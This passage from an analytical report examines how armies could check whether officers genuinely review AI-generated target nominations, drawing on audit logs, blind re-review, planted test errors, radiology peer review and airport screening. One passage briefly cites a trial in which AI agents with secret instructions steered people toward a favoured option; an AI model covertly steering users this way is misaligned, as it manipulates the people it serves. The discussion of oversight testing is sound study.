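Reviewer C can improve the record just by opening the summary, the image and both intercepts, which takes a few seconds per file, and will then score as highly as A on a check that counts opened items. Careless clicking leaves patterns, such as the same items opened in the same order for the same time whatever the target, but a patient reviewer can vary the order. The log is harder to fake when an inspector also checks active time and the reasons given, because C then has to sit at the screen and write something true about each file, which takes most of the effort of reading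 it.

What supervisors reward probably matters more than how well they detect cheating. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people using an automated aid made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An army that instead holds officers accountable for the number of items they open should expect them to open more items.

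Written reasons tend to become boilerplate. An officer with forty files left may type "consistent with enemy activity" forty times, much as doctors often give perfunctory reasons for dismissing software warnings. A supervisor can test for this by removing the target's name from a reason and asking a colleague to pick the matching file out of ten. A reason that fits all ten gives no information about the target. Requiring more detail takes time, and one extra minute on each of 1,000 files adds almost 17 hours of work. It also tempts officers to have a language model draft the reason from the system's own summary. The draft would be specific and fluent, but it would not be evidence that a person had checked anything.

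Reasons written after a strike are less reliable than reasons recorded when it was approved, because people may misremember as well as lie. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave professional pilots in a simulator a false message that an engine was on fire. Many who shut the engine down later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. Similarly, an officer who writes down why a strike seemed justified after learning that it went wrong may sincerely recall evidence that was not in the file. The log should therefore store the reason at the moment of decision and add any correction as a separate, dated entry.

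The last weakness is that the unit under suspicion often keeps the log. After the Minab school strike, Centcom's commander appointed a general from outside the command to investigate. This was a safeguard, but the general submitted the findings to Centcom, which still had them months later. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, found that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry had learned from its interviews. Nobody had ordered the detailed analysis that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the targeting databases, almost always carries out after such a strike. An American official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that analysis, and that the delay reflected failures going back years. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*,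 senior officials intended to publish nothing about Minab until after the elections. By contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to admit that a 2021 drone strike in Kabul had killed ten civilians.

An army could protect a log from tampering by its keepers without declassifying it. Every evening it could compute a hash of the day's entries and give the hash to a court or a parliamentary committee. The hash would disclose nothing about the targets, but if anyone later changed or deleted an entry, the log would no longer match it. This would not protect against an officer who entered a false reason that day.

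## What does an independent second review of a sample show?

An audit log can show that an officer opened both intercepts about the flour warehouse, but not whether the officer understood them. An independent re-review can test this by having a second reviewer judge a sample of past cases again without knowing the original decisions.

A headquarters could also sample the software's raw output to estimate how often the software is right, as Israeli intelligence staff reportedly did before they trusted Lavender's lists. But to learn how well the reviewers decide, the headquarters has to sample their decisions.

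### Drawing and preparing the sample

The sample needs to include rejections as well as the approvals that lead to strikes, because the error rate among approvals depends on the software as well as the reviewer. On Reviewer A's approved list, 3.4 percent of the targets are wrong, but Reviewer B, who approves everything, would produce an equally good list if the software were wrong only 3.4 percent of the time. Suppose a second reviewer checks 300 of A's 885 approvals and finds 10 mistakes, which suggests about 30 on the whole list. The second reviewer also checks A's 115 rejections and finds that 70 of those nominations were wrong. A therefore caught about 70 of 100 wrong nominations, an estimated detection rate of 70 percent.

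Including rejections in the sample also helps hide the first decision, because a second reviewer who knows that every file was approved knows what the first reviewer decided. The files should omit the first reviewer's name and rank and the system's score. If both officers can see the score and reject low-scoring files unread, they will agree on those files every time, and their agreement would look like careful work.

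A second reviewer who sees only the original file will probably repeat any mistake in it, but it would be unfair to judge the first reviewer against evidence he never had. Having the second reviewer judge twice solves both problems. He first records a verdict on the file exactly as it stood at the time of approval. He then judges again with evidence the first reviewer lacked, such as a newer image or a report from someone who knows the street. The first reviewer could have found any error that emerges in the first round, whereas an error that emerges only in the second is probably the fault of whoever assembled the file. At Minab, the analyst's 2019 remarks would have come up only in the second round.

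Medical researchers have used a similar sequence. In *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging*, reviewers first assessed old scans without knowing which patients had later developed a tumour. One of them then received the original reports and the tumour's eventual location, and judged whether the first radiologist should have seen the tumour.

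When the two reviewers disagree, someone has to decide who was right. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviews 46 studies in which a second radiologist read the same images. In one of them, from 1978, eight radiologists read 100 chest X-rays, and the researchers tried several ways of combining their answers. The most effective was to have a third reader, who did not know what the dispute was about, settle disagreements, which cut errors by 37 percent.

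Another of the studies, from 2001, suggests that reviewers should not confer. A single radiologist found 33 percent of the lung cancers on a set of chest X-rays. Two who read separately found 46 percent between them, while two who read together and agreed on an answer found 37 percent. Separate reading found more because a suspicion from either reader counted, but it also raised more false alarms.

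### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest result to report is the share of files on which the two reviewers agree. When most nominations are correct, that share will be high even if the first reviewer approves everything without checking. Cohen's kappa, a statistic Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

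A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose a perfect second reviewer judges all 1,000 nominations, approving the 900 correct ones and rejecting the 100 wrong ones. Reviewer A agrees on 855 approvals and 70 rejections, or 92.5 percent of nominations. But A approves 88.5 percent of nominations and the second reviewer approves 90 percent, so by chance they would both approve 79.65 percent and both reject 1.15 percent, for a total of 80.8 percent agreement.

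| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 92.5% | 90% | 80.8% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 80.8% | 90% | 80.8% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

Second reviewers also make mistakes. If the second reviewer is exactly as good as A and the two make their mistakes independently, they will agree on about 87 percent of files, with a kappa of only 0.37. The same second reviewer would agree with B on 88.5 percent. Ranking reviewers by raw agreement would therefore put B, who reads nothing, slightly ahead of A, who is careful. Kappa ranks them correctly, but A's score is far below the 0.8 or 0.9 that a headquarters might expect from a careful reviewer.

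Kappa also measures only agreement. Two officers who read the same misleading summary may agree on nearly everything and both be wrong, which is another reason to give the second reviewer fresh evidence.

### How many files the sample needs

Among 100 approvals, a perfect second reviewer would find, on average, about 3 mistakes by A and 10 by B or C. The count varies by chance, and a count of six is about equally likely from either kind of reviewer. If a supervisor treats seven or more mistakes as a failure, A will fail about 5 percent of the time, and B or C will pass about 12 percent of the time.

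With 300 approvals, the expected counts of wrong approvals are 10 and 30. A supervisor who uses 19 as the cutoff will misjudge either kind of reviewer about 1 percent of the time. The larger sample also gives a more precise estimate of A's detection rate. If 10 of 300 approvals are wrong, and the check on the 115 rejections is accurate, the rate is probably between 57 and 83 percent. If 3 of 100 are wrong, it could be from 48 to 93 percent, which doesn't establish that A stops even half of the mistakes.

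An army's approvals can include mistakes even when a review of a sample finds none. If the true error rate is 1 percent, a sample of 300 will contain no errors about one time in twenty, so an army that finds none can claim at most that the rate is probably below 1 percent. Over 37,000 approvals, 1 percent would be 370 people or places.

These figures assume a second reviewer who never errs. A reviewer only as good as A will miss some mistakes and object to some genuine targets. Out of 300 approvals, this reviewer would object to about 22 of A's and 34 or 35 of B's, and two-thirds of the objections to A's approvals would be wrong. A third reviewer is therefore needed before anyone disciplines an officer over the results.

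At A's average of five minutes a file, rechecking 300 approvals takes 25 hours for each officer under review. If searching for outside evidence raises the average to 20 minutes, it takes 100 hours. A headquarters could instead recheck 30 files from each of ten officers, which would give a usable error rate for the whole unit but would rarely show which officer was careless.

### Radiology's long trial

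American radiologists have for years rechecked one another's work through RADPEER, a programme run by the American College of Radiology (ACR). *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates*, by Goldberg-Stein, Frigini and colleagues, reports that more than 18,000 radiologists in over 1,100 groups took part. According to the ACR, the review fits into ordinary work because a radiologist reading a new scan scores the accuracy of the report on any earlier scan of the same part of the body. A score of 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable miss, and higher scores mean a more serious one. The 2016 revision shortened the scale from four points to three.

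In RADPEER reviews, the second radiologist sees the first one's conclusion, and disagreement rates are very low. *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* covers 29,044 reviews by 66 radiologists at a private practice that used the RADPEER scale. The reviewers disagreed with the earlier report in 0.69 percent of cases and considered the disagreement clinically significant in 0.42 percent of all cases.

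Outside reviewers find more errors in readings of medical scans than internal reviewers do. The American Medical Foundation's *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) reports significant errors in 3 to 4 percent of imaging studies, up to ten times the rate from internal RADPEER reviews. The foundation carries out external reviews, so it has an interest in that comparison, and hospital departments may handle harder cases than a private outpatient practice. But Geijer and Geijer's review includes a quality-control team that disagreed with 4.4 percent of more than 11,000 reports from six departments. Disagreement rates across the studies they reviewed ranged from 0.4 to 22 percent, depending on the type of scan and on who reviewed whose work.

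A University of Michigan study by William Masch and colleagues, *“Concordance” Revisited*, re-examined 119 preliminary reports on abdominal CT scans that the senior radiologists who signed them off had marked as having no major discrepancy. Nine specialists from emergency medicine, internal medicine and radiology compared the preliminary and final reports without knowing how the senior radiologists had scored them. Depending on the specialty, they found major discrepancies in 14 to 31 percent of the reports. Trainees wrote the preliminary reports, which were not part of RADPEER, and specialties may differ on what counts as major. Even so, it seems very unlikely that none of the 119 had a major discrepancy.

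The researchers quoted in Radiology Business blame the gap on the lack of blinding, a wish to avoid conflict with colleagues, and uncertainty about which differences matter to patients. Some programmes' rules make the awkwardness worse. In the pilot that *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* describes, radiologists learned the result of every review of their work. Anyone whose report scored 2 or worse had to go back over the scan, and a committee looked at the more serious scores. A reviewer could spare both radiologists this follow-up by giving a 1. Radiologists also left 24 percent of the assigned reviews undone, and one did only 26 percent of his or her share.

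Radiologists are more willing to correct juniors than peers, because correcting juniors is part of their job. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* reports that consultants found discrepancies in 14.5 percent of 993 scans, though only 1.8 percent were major. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* gives a rate of 14 percent for 1,250 scans. Trainees also make more mistakes, so it is unclear how much of the difference from peer review comes from candour.

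Even with blinding, reviewers would still disagree about what counts as an error. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, Leila Bender and colleagues gave 21 radiologists a set of known discrepancies to score on the RADPEER scale. The radiologists' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.11, and it rose only to 0.20 when the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, serious or not. In 20 of the cases, the radiologists disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy at all.

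Re-review can therefore become a rubber stamp itself. If second reviewers reported only one in ten of the mistakes they should have found, 300 of B's approvals would yield three errors instead of 30. An army could then truthfully announce that independent officers had rechecked its decisions and disputed only 1 percent of them, although 10 percent were wrong. Including both approvals and rejections in the sample offers some protection. A second reviewer who approves every file will disagree with all of A's rejections, which produces a kappa of zero. This check would not expose him if the first reviewer were B, who has no rejections to disagree with. Software such as Palantir's re-checking function for Maven avoids the problem of reluctance to contradict a colleague, but it may draw on the same faulty data as the original nomination.

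Many radiology departments have since adopted peer learning, in which colleagues bring instructive mistakes to a group for discussion and nobody gets a score. This removes much of the reason to keep quiet about mistakes, and is probably a better way to improve people's work. But because staff pick cases that interest them, the number of mistakes they discuss can't be used to estimate how often mistakes happen. An army that wanted to both improve work and measure error rates would have to run a scored, blind sample separately from its training sessions.

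### Reviewing targets before and after a strike

A tumour that a radiologist misses will usually become apparent later, so someone can check who was right, but a strike may bury the evidence under rubble. A second review is therefore most useful before the attack, when another officer's objection can still save lives. Officers have time to recheck a random sample of deliberate targets, but for targets that appear during an operation, the recheck will nearly always come too late.

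A review done after the strike can still show how well the first officer judged the file, as long as the second reviewer finishes the first round of review before learning the result. Someone who has read that the missile hit a school is more likely to notice the football pitch in the old image.

It is harder to determine whether the target was genuine, and investigators will often be unable to tell. The results need a separate column for those cases. Suppose investigators can settle only 100 of 300 sampled cases and find 10 mistakes among them. An army might report 10 errors in 300, or about 3 percent, which is Reviewer A's rate. The rate among the settled cases is 10 percent, which is Reviewer B's. Even that rate could mislead if the settled cases were unusual, for example because journalists had already reached the site.

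Settling cases takes staff, and the Pentagon has lost most of the people who did it. In 2022 it adopted a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions to reduce civilian harm and investigate it properly, with a deadline of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported in May that the department had not fully achieved any of the objectives. It had made progress on all of them by February 2025, but then officials proposed deep cuts. Many parts of the department stopped work, although Defense Secretary Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026.

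Several of the findings apply directly to re-review. Most regional commands had set up cells to assess harm after strikes, but only a few had practised using them. The Joint Staff, which coordinates the armed services, had not set minimum standards for an assessment, such as a list of questions to answer or sources to consult. Without them, two cells could assess the same strike and reach different verdicts because only one had checked a map. The Joint Staff also had not set how certain an officer must be before treating a target as positively identified. The Army stopped funding a central database of harm reports, which had also failed its user tests.

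The plan had also revived red teams, independent groups that look for reasons a target identification might be wrong. These are the closest thing in American practice to a second review before a strike. The Army reopened its training school for them in 2023 and later stopped funding the instructors.

The inspectors examined whether the department had built the means to review strikes, and did not judge any strikes. The department disputed parts of the findings. Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, replied that it was complying with the law because its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence still had full-time staff, and he saw no need for the compliance plan that the inspectors recommended. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the centre had shrunk from 40 people to nine in 2025. Officials told him that it could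 not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The centre had also developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. If the assistant relies on the same intelligence as the targeting software, its assessments will be faster but not independent.

The effect on the war with Iran was plain by May. On the day the inspectors' findings became public, the top American commander of the war said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) quotes a 2025 memo from his command, Centcom, that warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification" if the programme shrank. Centcom said it needed at least nine people for this work, but it kept only one. In April 2026 Colby proposed restarting the programme with 70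 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size.

Even a well-staffed programme of this kind would measure civilian harm, which is slightly different from whether reviewers approved correctly identified targets. ProPublica notes that the Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in Yemen in the spring of 2025. That count doesn't show how many targets were misidentified, because civilians can die in an attack on a correctly identified target, and a wrongly identified building may be empty. To judge its reviewers, an army would have to record whether each target matched its description in the file, as well as who died there.

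### Who picks the files and who judges them

A unit that chooses its own cases for re-review can get a good result by sending the well-documented ones. Even honest selection distorts the error rate. In two Norwegian studies that Geijer and Geijer include, the radiologist who first read a scan decided whether a colleague should check it, and the checks led to clinically important changes in 14 percent of abdominal scans and 9 percent of chest scans. The radiologists had probably sent their hardest cases, so those rates would overstate how often they make mistakes in their ordinary work.

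A random draw by someone outside the unit avoids both problems, provided that the second reviewers finish the list. If they can skip a quarter of it, as the radiologists in the pilot did, they can skip the files they would rather not dispute. An army should publish how many sampled files nobody reviewed. It should also say which strikes it left out of the draw, since a rule that excludes any strike under investigation would remove the strikes most likely to be mistakes.

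The definition of an error leaves almost as much room to influence the result. Under a loose rule, a strike on a Hamas clerk counts as correct because he was affiliated with the group. A rule that counts only mistakes a reasonable officer should have caught excuses the first reviewer whenever the file was misleading. An army could then report no errors while its software kept sending reviewers misleading files. The review should still separate understandable misses from careless ones, as RADPEER does, but the headline figure should include both. The army also has to settle the definition before anyone opens the files.

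Choosing the second reviewer is the hardest part, because the people who know enough to judge a target mostly belong to the same army as the first reviewer, and often to the same unit. A captain who rechecks a colonel's approvals may fear that disagreeing will hurt their career, and two officers who check each other's work have an incentive to be lenient. Removing names helps less in a small headquarters, where people recognise one another's cases.

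Outside reviewers also answer to superiors. The inspector general's office is formally independent, but Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that President Trump abruptly dismissed the previous inspector general, and that the successor's earlier links to the administration have raised doubts about the office's political independence. It adds that many of the report's findings match earlier research by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war. Wes Bryant, who used to run harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, told The Intercept that the report was a "whitewash" because it played down how much the department had dismantled.

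Commands reported their own progress on the plan through a shared tracking tool, which one Pentagon official called incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff said it had verified those reports and had asked for supporting documents. The inspectors could not confirm this because officials refused them access to the tool and would not let them observe a meeting of the committee in charge. An independent second reviewer of targets would need a guaranteed right to see the files, or they would see only the cases the unit chose to show.

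## Can planted errors test whether reviewers are checking?

An independent re-review depends on finding out which nominations were wrong, which is often impossible after a strike. A planted error avoids this problem because the army makes the nomination wrong on purpose, then gives it to a reviewer who doesn't know it is a test. The share of planted errors that a reviewer rejects directly measures the detection rate, which the other indicators can only measure indirectly.

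### What 50 planted errors measure

Suppose an army adds 50 planted errors to the 1,000 nominations used earlier, along with 50 nominations that it has already confirmed as genuine.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors rejected | 35 | 0 | 6 |
| Plausible range for the detection rate | 55–82% | 0–7% | 5–24% |
| Genuine nominations rejected | 2 or 3 | 0 | 6 |

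The test separates Reviewer A, who checks carefully, from B, who approves everything, and C, who rejects at random. It also detects automation bias missed by timers and audit logs, because a reviewer with that bias will approve most of the planted errors.

The genuine nominations matter because a reviewer who rejected every file would catch all 50 planted errors. An army that could not spare them could compare the reviewer's rejection rate on planted errors with the rate on their ordinary queue instead. Reviewer A rejects 70 percent of planted errors but only 11.5 percent of ordinary nominations, while Reviewer C rejects 11.5 percent of both.

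With all three rates, the army can also estimate how often its software is wrong, by applying the correction epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Base rate of error = (rejection rate − false-rejection rate) / (detection rate − false-rejection rate)

For A, this is (11.5 − 5) / (70 − 5), or 10 percent, which is the true figure in the example. The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If planted errors were easier to spot, and A caught 90 percent of them, the army would estimate that 7.6 percent of nominations were wrong and expect about eight mistakes on A's approved list, which actually contains 30.

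Planted errors take little time to review, but building files that look real takes more effort. At A's average of five minutes a file, reviewing 50 takes about four hours. A second officer would need about 35 hours to recheck 300 of A's approvals and all 115 rejections, which would produce a similar range for the detection rate.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have tested working staff this way for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the method, called threat image projection. Software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener must decide whether the bag is safe. When a screener spots the weapon, the system immediately reveals that it was fictional. It also records every answer and calculates the share of fictional threats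 each screener caught. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88 percent of the fictional threats. Earlier studies had found rates of about 80 and 90 percent. These figures would be less impressive if screeners could tell which threats were fake, and an ethnographer had reported that they recognised some images by their artificial look.

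To find out how common this was, the researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from the airport's own machines. The screeners judged 34 percent unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. In trays of loose items, 65 percent of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8 percent of those inside bags.

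Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overstate how often screeners would catch a real weapon. They still consider the scores a fair way to compare screeners, because those who do well on fictional threats also do well in a separate certification test.

Undercover tests suggest that the overstatement could be large. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95 percent for baggage screeners. The figure comes from tests at American airports, reported by ABC News in 2015, in which agents got mock explosives or banned weapons past security in 67 of 70 attempts. Some of those failures involved body scanners or pat-downs, so the 95 percent isn't directly comparable to the 88. But an army that copied the airports would be wise to use its scores to compare reviewers or track one unit over time, and to treat the absolute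 scores as a best case.

### When errors are rare

Airports also plant threats because people tend to miss things they rarely see, which is called the low-prevalence effect. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people who rarely see a target also raise fewer false alarms and are quicker to answer that nothing is there.

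*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer "nothing there" (a shift in criterion, in signal detection theory), but their ability to tell a target from a distraction (d') did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The average shift in criterion may be exaggerated because the smaller studies reported larger effects.

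In target review, wrong nominations are the rare cases. If engineers improved the software until only 10 nominations in 1,000 were wrong, Reviewer A would probably catch fewer than the usual 70 percent of them. Better software can therefore make reviewers worse at catching errors even if they try just as hard.

Adding 50 planted errors would raise the share of wrong files that A sees from 1 percent to almost 6 percent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of mixture helps. In the experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10 percent of the displays. In one block, some students saw 50 extra displays that contained a T, scattered among the others, and each was followed by a message pointing it out. These students found more of the real Ts in that block, and their false alarms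 did not increase.

In a second experiment, though, the students looked for either a T or an O, and when every planted display contained the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. The students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, but they did not inspect more of the display before giving up.

Planted errors need to cover the kinds of mistake the software makes. If they were all out-of-date photographs, reviewers might learn to check dates but still miss other mistakes, such as linking a phone to a militant who has given it to his brother. The army should also report a detection rate for each kind of mistake. This requires a large test, because fifty errors spread over five kinds leave only ten of each, too few to estimate a reviewer's rate for each kind precisely.

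Planted errors also have drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect and only one helped. That remedy inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also raised false alarms, which in targeting would mean refusing more genuine targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. An army that mainly wants to catch more mistakes might do as well by having a second officer review each recommendation.

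The low-prevalence effect also complicates the measurement, because a test that makes wrong files more common measures reviewers who expect wrong files. Their vigilance may fade when the tests stop, so an army shouldn't test for one month and apply the result to the whole year.

Feedback on reviewers' other decisions also matters. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards "nothing there" was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. If an army told its reviewers after each strike that the target had been genuine, it could similarly make them readier to approve. Almost all of this research used pictures that people judge within seconds, so it probably applies better to a satellite image than to a long file of intercepts.

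### Experiments with wrong advice

A targeting reviewer sees a wrong nomination together with the software's recommendation to accept it, whereas a screener in threat image projection gets no machine advice that the bag is safe. Studies in which the advice was wrong are a closer match to targeting review.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade for suspicion of cancer, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, readers at every level of experience gave the right grade about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 percent, and the most experienced about 45 percent. The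 researchers also counted readers as wrong if they rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong grade, so readers may have rejected the advice more often than these figures suggest.

A software fault in Pennsylvania led to a more encouraging result. Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline uses software that gives each report of abuse or neglect a risk score, which staff see when they decide whether to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some scores because of a technical fault. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff had seen with the correctly calculated ones. Staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

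Nobody had planned a test, so these were real decisions by staff who did not know their responses would be studied. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which did not depend on the score. An officer who sees only the phone data behind a nomination has much less information for checking the machine's recommendation. The correct score was only a prediction, so the study is better evidence of whether staff noticed bad scores than of whether they made the right decision for each child.

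More recent work is closer to the mammography result. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review the messages. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they caught missing information about as often as false statements.

Language models that check medical notes have much more trouble with missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tried five kinds of remedy, and none made the models detect omissions well enough to be used on a single note. This failure is relevant to targeting because the Minab file was wrong partly through omitting the analyst's 2019 remarks. Before an army relies on software to re-check its targets, it could test the software with the same planted errors it gives its reviewers, including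 files with the crucial document removed.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option. People chose that option 86 percent of the time. It was not necessarily the worse option, so the trial measured how far an AI can steer people, which is a little different from how many of its mistakes they miss.

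People may also rely on a machine more the longer they use it. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which people grew more reliant on systems that gave them direct answers. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. A test at the end of a training course could therefore overstate how well reviewers will catch errors after six months with software that is nearly always right.

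None of these studies involved targets or soldiers. Still, the doctors in them caught between a fifth and a half of the errors they were shown, so Reviewer A's 70 percent looks optimistic.

### Planting a false target

A fictional gun disappears from the screen once the screener has answered, but if a reviewer approves a fictional target, the file moves a step closer to a strike. Test data has entered live military systems before. In November 1979, a training scenario simulating a Soviet missile attack got into the warning computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command. Fighters took off before officers checked the radars and satellites and established that there was no attack.

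Planted errors are safest in an exercise, on a system with no connection to any weapon. Headquarters exercises already use invented events, and evaluators can follow a planted error through the whole chain. If the first reviewer misses 30 percent of the errors and the lawyer stops a fifth of those, 24 percent reach the commander. But everyone knows it is an exercise, so reviewers may not check as they would in a real operation. Approving too much will not kill anyone, there is no demand for real targets, and a general may be watching.

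Planting errors in the live queue would show how reviewers behave during routine work, but the army would have to withdraw each error reliably. The software could remove each planted file as soon as the reviewer decides, and tell the reviewer that it was a test. As a second barrier, the program that assigns weapons could accept only nominations on a separate list of real ones, which would stop a planted file even if the software failed to remove it. The file could also show the reviewer a real town on the map while its stored coordinates pointed to open sea.

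These barriers protect against faults in the software much better than against what people do. An officer in a hurry might read the location off the map and pass it on by radio. An analyst might copy a false detail from a planted file into a genuine one before the software withdrew it. The risk is lowest at the first intelligence check, where several people still stand between the file and an attack. Planting an error at the commander's final approval would be reckless, because that approval is the order to strike. Commanders could be tested only in exercises, so the people with the most authority would face the less realistic test.

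Live tests also take time away from real work. Fifty planted files in a queue of 1,000 add about 5 percent to the workload. In a fast campaign, they could delay a decision on an urgent target or shorten the checks on other targets.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which offers organisations guidance on supervising AI agents, suggests creating planted errors by either inventing bad cases or replaying near misses. For replayed cases, it recommends first establishing the right answer with plenty of time and resources, then comparing that answer with what reviewers catch at their normal workload.

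Mistakes that came to light only after a strike, or in the second round of a re-review, would make a harder and fairer test than nominations that an army's reviewers have already refused. Refused nominations are the obvious source of replays, but each one is an error that somebody was able to spot, so a test built from them would be too easy. The old image of the Minab compound would be a good model for a replay of the harder kind.

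Mistaken identity is the hardest error to plant. If the only sign that a phone has changed hands is a report in another database, the test needs a false report in that database too, where an analyst working on another case might believe it. The test's designers therefore need to know how the software fails, what real intelligence looks like, and which other systems they could contaminate. The US Army's red teams would be natural candidates for this work, but they no longer have their instructors.

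Public reporting does not show whether any armed force plants errors among live nominations. The main investigations of Lavender and Maven describe no such test, although an army that ran one would have good reason to keep it secret. Civilian practice with AI is not far ahead. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies disclose how many deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents their staff override, to check for rubber-stamping. They report that outside testers have planted failures to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody had published a comparable test of the people behind those monitors. In medicine, by contrast, American law requires clinical laboratories to test samples whose correct results only the regulator knows.

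### How people can game the test

An army that wants a good score can plant errors that nobody could miss, much as filler nominations inflate the rejection rate. If 30 of the 50 were absurd, Reviewer B would score 60 percent, which would look like substantive approval. Testers could remove most of the absurd errors by having someone sort the planted files in 15 seconds each and discarding any that this person catches. Airport systems log how often screeners miss each fictional threat. An army could likewise publish the miss rate for each kind of planted error without revealing anything about its real targets.

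Reviewers can also learn to recognise the tests. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, each fictional threat appeared about 376 times a year on average, often enough for regular staff to remember some of them. Targeting files are more distinctive than X-rays of guns, and reviewers will tell colleagues about them, so each planted file can be used only once or twice in a small headquarters. To check whether planted files stand out, an army could mix them with real ones and ask experienced officers to pick out the fakes. If the officers do much better than chance, the reviewers' detection rate is probably inflated.

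Warnings have the same effect as recognition. Pistillo and colleagues note that tests of this kind plausibly overstate detection, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. A unit that knows an inspection is coming on Thursday can review slowly that day and go back to 20 seconds a file on Friday. Planting a few errors at random every week leaves no test day to prepare for. Timing the reviews also helps. If reviewers spend six minutes a file during the test period and one minute in the weeks around it, on a similar mix of targets, the score applies only to the test period.

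Permanent testing distorts reviewers' decisions because they know that some of the files are fake. A reviewer might approve a doubtful target, assuming that if it is wrong, it is probably a test and someone will withdraw it. Another might refuse anything slightly odd to protect a score, which would be detectable as a higher false-rejection rate on genuine nominations. The first habit is much more dangerous, but the army can discourage it by telling reviewers how few of their files are planted and treating every missed error as if the strike had gone ahead.

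## What do overridden medical alerts suggest?

Armies keep their reviewers' decisions secret, but researchers have been publishing hospital records of a similar kind of decision for more than twenty years. When a doctor enters a prescription on a computer, decision-support software compares it with the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results. If the software finds a possible danger, such as an antibiotic that would strengthen the effect of a blood thinner, it shows an alert. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, which means dismissing it and going ahead. Doctors override most alerts. Many alerts are trivial, and as their number grows doctors may stop reading them and dismiss the important ones too, a decline in attention called alert fatigue.

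A 90 percent override rate for medical alerts corresponds to a 90 percent approval rate for targeting recommendations, even though overriding an alert, like rejecting a target, means overruling the machine. In a hospital, the doctor proposes the drug and the software warns against it, while in targeting the software proposes the target and the reviewer may object. The easiest response is therefore to dismiss the alert in the first setting and approve the target in the second.

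| Medicine | Targeting |
|---|---|
| Alert that the doctor ought to act on | Wrong nomination |
| Alert that the doctor can safely ignore | Correct nomination |
| Override | Approval |
| Justified override | Correct approval |
| Unjustified override | Missed error |
| Prescription changed because of the alert | Rejection |

The actions paired in the table may have different motives. Doctors often dismiss alerts because they distrust the software, whereas reviewers with automation bias approve targets because they trust it.

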